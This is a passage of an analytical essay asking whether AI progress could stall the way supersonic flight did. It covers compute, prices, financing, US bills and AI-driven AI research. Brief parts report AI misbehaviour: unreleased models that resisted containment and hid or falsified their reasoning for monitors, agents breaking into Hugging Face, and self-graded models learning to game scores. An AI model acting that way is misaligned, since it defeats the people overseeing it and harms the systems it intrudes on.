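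Power and construction add delays that money can only partly remove. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that training a large model takes months and gigawatts of electricity, and that new data centres take years to build. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which extrapolates trends in computing, investment, data and energy to 2030, calls growth in computing the key to AI progress. If that is right, a slowdown in spending would also slow the growth of AI capabilities.

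However, AI is getting cheaper to use very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

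The estimate covers the price of benchmark answers, which is only part of the cost of useful work. One reader said that companies also pay for retries, checking and the person who signs off the result, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the price cut. Roodman and Bye warn against treating their numbers as exact.

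The figure describes the cost of matching what some model could already do, so even if it is accurate, the best models can become more expensive to run as they do more. Suppose the best model costs $1 a question today, and the same quality of answer will cost 7.7 cents in a year. If the new best model is 20 times as expensive to run as one that matches today's best, it will cost $1.54 a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that much of the improvement in benchmark scores came from models that cost more to run.

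OpenAI's own researchers, for example, used so much more AI as it got cheaper that the list price of their daily use roughly quadrupled in about two months. Mink reports in The Rundown AI, an industry newsletter, that the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 by October. Emberson found the same pace by fitting a trend to the company's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

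Falling prices can even make frontier development harder to pay for. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the 13-fold figure, estimates the average decline since 2023, but prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of capability. At first the price of that capability falls by 66% a quarter, so after six months it is down by almost nine-tenths. An airline that bought a faster aircraft could expect it to stay fast for 20 years, but a developer that spent billions on training has only a short time to charge a premium before cheaper models catch up.

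The same study found that AI gets cheaper six times as fast as computing does. If that compares rates on a logarithmic scale, as the other figures suggest, a dollar buys about 50% more computing each year. Developers whose budgets stopped growing could then enlarge their training runs by only that much a year, and the fivefold increase they now make in one year would take nearly four years.

Better methods could make up for some of that, and OpenAI may have found some such methods. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the company's figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. The figures measure log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and a lower value means that the model predicts the text better. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times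 as fast. If the company used natural logarithms, the probability that its models typically gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

One company's code is a narrow test, and the figures don't separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets. But they are evidence against the belief, common in late 2024, that this basic stage of training had stopped producing gains.

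### Revenue and borrowing

Customers are paying for much of the growth. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 that Todd covers.

Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the two companies' combined revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If the two started a year with equal revenue and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold, their total would grow 6.75-fold. The next year Anthropic would have a larger share, so the total would grow faster even though neither company had sped up. The acceleration is therefore weaker evidence of rising demand than it looks, but even OpenAI's revenue is growing about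 as fast as its spending on computing.

Airlines never had to finance anything on this scale to fly faster, and much of the money for AI is borrowed. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

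In one form of circular financing, a chip supplier invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the supplier's chips. The deal makes both companies look healthier, and if one gets into trouble, so does the other. Lenders who noticed this could all cut their lending at once.

A credit squeeze could then stall training computation while customers still wanted better models. That would be more like the end of Apollo, when one government's decision cut off the money, than the slow choices that kept airliners subsonic. But the stall might not last as long as the one after Apollo. NASA lost the ability to build its Moon rocket, whereas data centres would keep running under new owners and chipmakers would still have other customers.

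### Whether more capability stays worth paying for

Faster flights lost their appeal partly because the flight was only one part of the trip. Extra AI capability can similarly add little value on tasks that models already do well. Someone who wants a letter translated gains little from a model that can also prove theorems, and will choose a cheaper model that translates just as well.

Erdil argues that this is the wrong place to look, since most of the economic gain from AI will come from tasks it can't do yet. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table in the Harvard Business Review showing what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Unlike a faster aircraft, which makes the same journey in less time, a more capable model may do a job that no machine could do before.

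The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that language models could automate about 20% of tasks in the United States, measured by wages, and that perhaps 23% of those would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would save about 30% of the labour on these tasks, and labour is about half of their cost, so they would become about 15% cheaper. Erdil calculates that total output would then rise by about 0.8% over ten years (Acemoglu's own figure is 0.7%).

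Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that only gets better at what it already does. If the same percentage held worldwide, it would be worth a little under $1 trillion a year, about what the AI industry already invests, and AI companies would collect only part of it. Present spending is therefore hard to justify unless models learn to do new kinds of work, so investors would be quick to leave if several generations of models improved only at work they could already do.

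Slow steps elsewhere can limit the benefit of new AI abilities, just as time spent at the airport limits the benefit of a faster plane. *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance less than the digital parts. A model that designs a drug in an afternoon saves little time if the trials still take years. The report also predicts strong incentives and funding to speed up such bottlenecks, whereas aircraft manufacturers could not shorten security queues.

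A few kinds of buyer would probably still want a more capable model after most users had lost interest.

AI researchers are the clearest case. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports an OpenAI survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the company's best agents. Passengers never valued Concorde that highly, although the survey question was hypothetical and OpenAI makes the agents.

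Competition also forces AI developers to keep improving their models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the best ones by a year or less, so a company that stops improving its models soon competes with ones that are almost free to use. Airlines also reserved Concordes for fear of falling behind, but that fear vanished once the first few airlines cancelled. When an AI company drops out, its customers go to its rivals, which so far have gained from building more capable models.

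Armed forces paid for speed when airlines would not, and they may do the same for AI, because a slightly better model could find a flaw in an opponent's software first. But military funding does not guarantee endless progress, as no air force has officially beaten the SR-71's speed record in 50 years.

### Law and public harm

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would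 set no binding federal safety standards.

A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing models.

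Some of the pressure to limit AI comes from its developers, whereas aircraft manufacturers never asked for a ban on sonic booms. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that Congress impose a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days on newly trained breakthrough models, during which the company could not use the new model to develop the next one.

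Amodei's proposal would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose a company trains a breakthrough model every six months, and all work on the next one has to wait for the freeze to end. Each cycle would then take eight or nine months, slowing the pace by a quarter to a third. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model during the freeze.

Sonic booms were easy to legislate against because they happened at a known moment, everyone under the flight path heard them, and nobody doubted their cause. The government could also test them on the public before the industry existed, and the ban took effect three years before Concorde carried a passenger. The worst harms feared from AI would affect everyone, but they have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. Voters have a stronger reason to write to Congress about a bang they hear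 every morning than about a small chance of disaster.

Lawmakers can still pass strict laws against uncertain harms after a frightening event. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A similar break-in at a bank or a hospital would give the public a specific harm and a company to blame, and the present bills have neither behind them.

A law would also need something to measure. In 1973 the FAA could ban flight above a certain speed without knowing how loud a boom people would accept. Legislators would have a harder time with AI because capability has no natural unit. They could limit training computation, which is easy to count, but developers have already improved models without increasing model size, so capability might also keep rising under a computation limit. A law that tested each model directly would depend on tests that are becoming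 too easy for the best models.

The other condition is that the law can be enforced. Anyone on the ground can hear a supersonic aircraft, but a company can train and use a model inside its own data centres without outsiders noticing. A US law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue, much as the US ban on supersonic flight over land left airlines free to fly at those speeds over the oceans. Airlines rarely did so because the aircraft cost too much to run, but AI developers abroad would have more reason to continue.

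### Public models and private ones

The gap between record and service levels also exists in AI. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the two companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many of their employees doubt the companies can release them safely. The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

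The sources were anonymous, and a company that has just gone public, as Anthropic has, may not mind being known for models too powerful to release. But many of the sources were criticising their own executives, whom they expected to put profit before safety. Some of the unreleased models' results are also public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

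Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If they did, the best public model might stay at the same level for years while the best private one kept improving. Several things could bring this about:

- A company may be unable to make a model safe enough for millions of strangers but trust its own staff to use it under supervision.
- A law such as the MONITOR Act could hold up a release without stopping the company from training and using the model.
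- Computing power is scarce, and a company may earn more in the long run by using its best model for research than by renting it out.

Outsiders could easily mistake this for a stall in AI itself. Epoch AI's index and METR's graph depend mainly on models that outside researchers can test, so both would flatten. This would be the reverse of the error with aircraft, where a chart of military speed records is a poor guide to how fast passengers can fly.

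However, public and private AI capability are more closely linked than the speeds of airliners and spy planes. A government paid for the SR-71, so it did not need ticket sales. AI developers fund new models partly with revenue from old ones, and customers would have less reason to pay more each year for a product that had stopped improving. Prices for a fixed level of performance also fall so fast that revenue from an ageing model would soon shrink. A company could avoid this problem by selling a model's results instead of access to it. Mills describes one version, in which the company keeps the model private and outsiders get products for business, science or mathematics.

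The companies have not committed to any of this. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its staff would still be using the model. It also said it might hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

### AI that does AI research

The main objection to comparing AI with aircraft is that AI models now do AI research, whereas faster aircraft did not help design their successors. If each generation of models helps build the next, progress could speed up even as the next step gets harder.

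AI's help with AI research would prevent a stall only if a lack of research would otherwise cause one. For decades, engineers have used computers to design chips, so faster processors helped to create their successors. Clock rates still stopped rising in 2004 because better design tools could not lower the voltage.

The best-documented figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). It estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI points out that researchers had also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come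 from people choosing tasks better.

Each day, researchers ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, eleven times as much as before. They also complained about the agents' poor research judgment. In interviews, they said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but that its coding agent had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

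By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Yet by September AI was making 91.3% of the company's code changes, according to Huxiu. Only 11.9% of the changes submitted for merging were fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions.

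Amdahl's law, which explains why extra processor cores stop helping, also explains how AI can write nearly all the code without speeding up research much. If the autonomous share were 11.9% across all research work and that part took no time, the rest would still take 88.1% of the original time, and research would be only 1.14 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR discusses a similar case for Anthropic. If researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, and each piece of code needs its share of that other work, even instant coding can only double their output.

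A month after the October report, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. His statement is compatible with the October report. AI may have done much of the work while the company's rate of progress stayed the same, if new ideas also became harder to find. But the October report is better evidence, because it contained measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was promoting new products.

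The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress on clearly defined tasks had risen by a factor of 1.9, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The index is less reliable than an outside measurement, partly because Claude supplied some of the ratings behind it.

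Even if Claude's 26% had taken no time at all, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast, not 1.9. To reach 1.9 by saving time alone, AI would have had to do 47% of the work instantly. The difference could come from Claude's help with the tasks that people led, or from larger budgets and better training methods. Researchers' own estimates are also inconclusive. METR (2026) cites surveys that put the productivity gain at about twofold and fourfold, and notes that both came with warnings about how to read them.

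The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that Anthropic's models may have sped up in late 2025 because Anthropic reached an improvement in training that OpenAI had reached a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced large-scale training for reasoning. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's later speedup was by about the same factor. If AI assistance had caused it, one would expect OpenAI, which also uses agents heavily, to have sped up a second time.

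The fall in log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since early 2026 may be that second speed-up. Training for reasoning can't explain it, because the models were measured before that training. The timing and the researchers' remark about GPT-6.2 Astra both fit the spread of research agents. But a good idea from a person, or a much larger training budget, would produce the same curve. In October, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

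Fully automated research would still be limited by computing power. New ideas have to be tested in training runs, which need chips and electricity, and a thousand automated researchers sharing one data centre would spend much of their time waiting for it. Huxiu adds that researchers have no automatic way to check whether a new model design will turn out well, and that a model that grades its own work may learn to produce whatever scores well. Agents could ease the shortage by finding ways to learn more from each experiment. How much this would help depends on how quickly they can find new methods as the easy ones run out.
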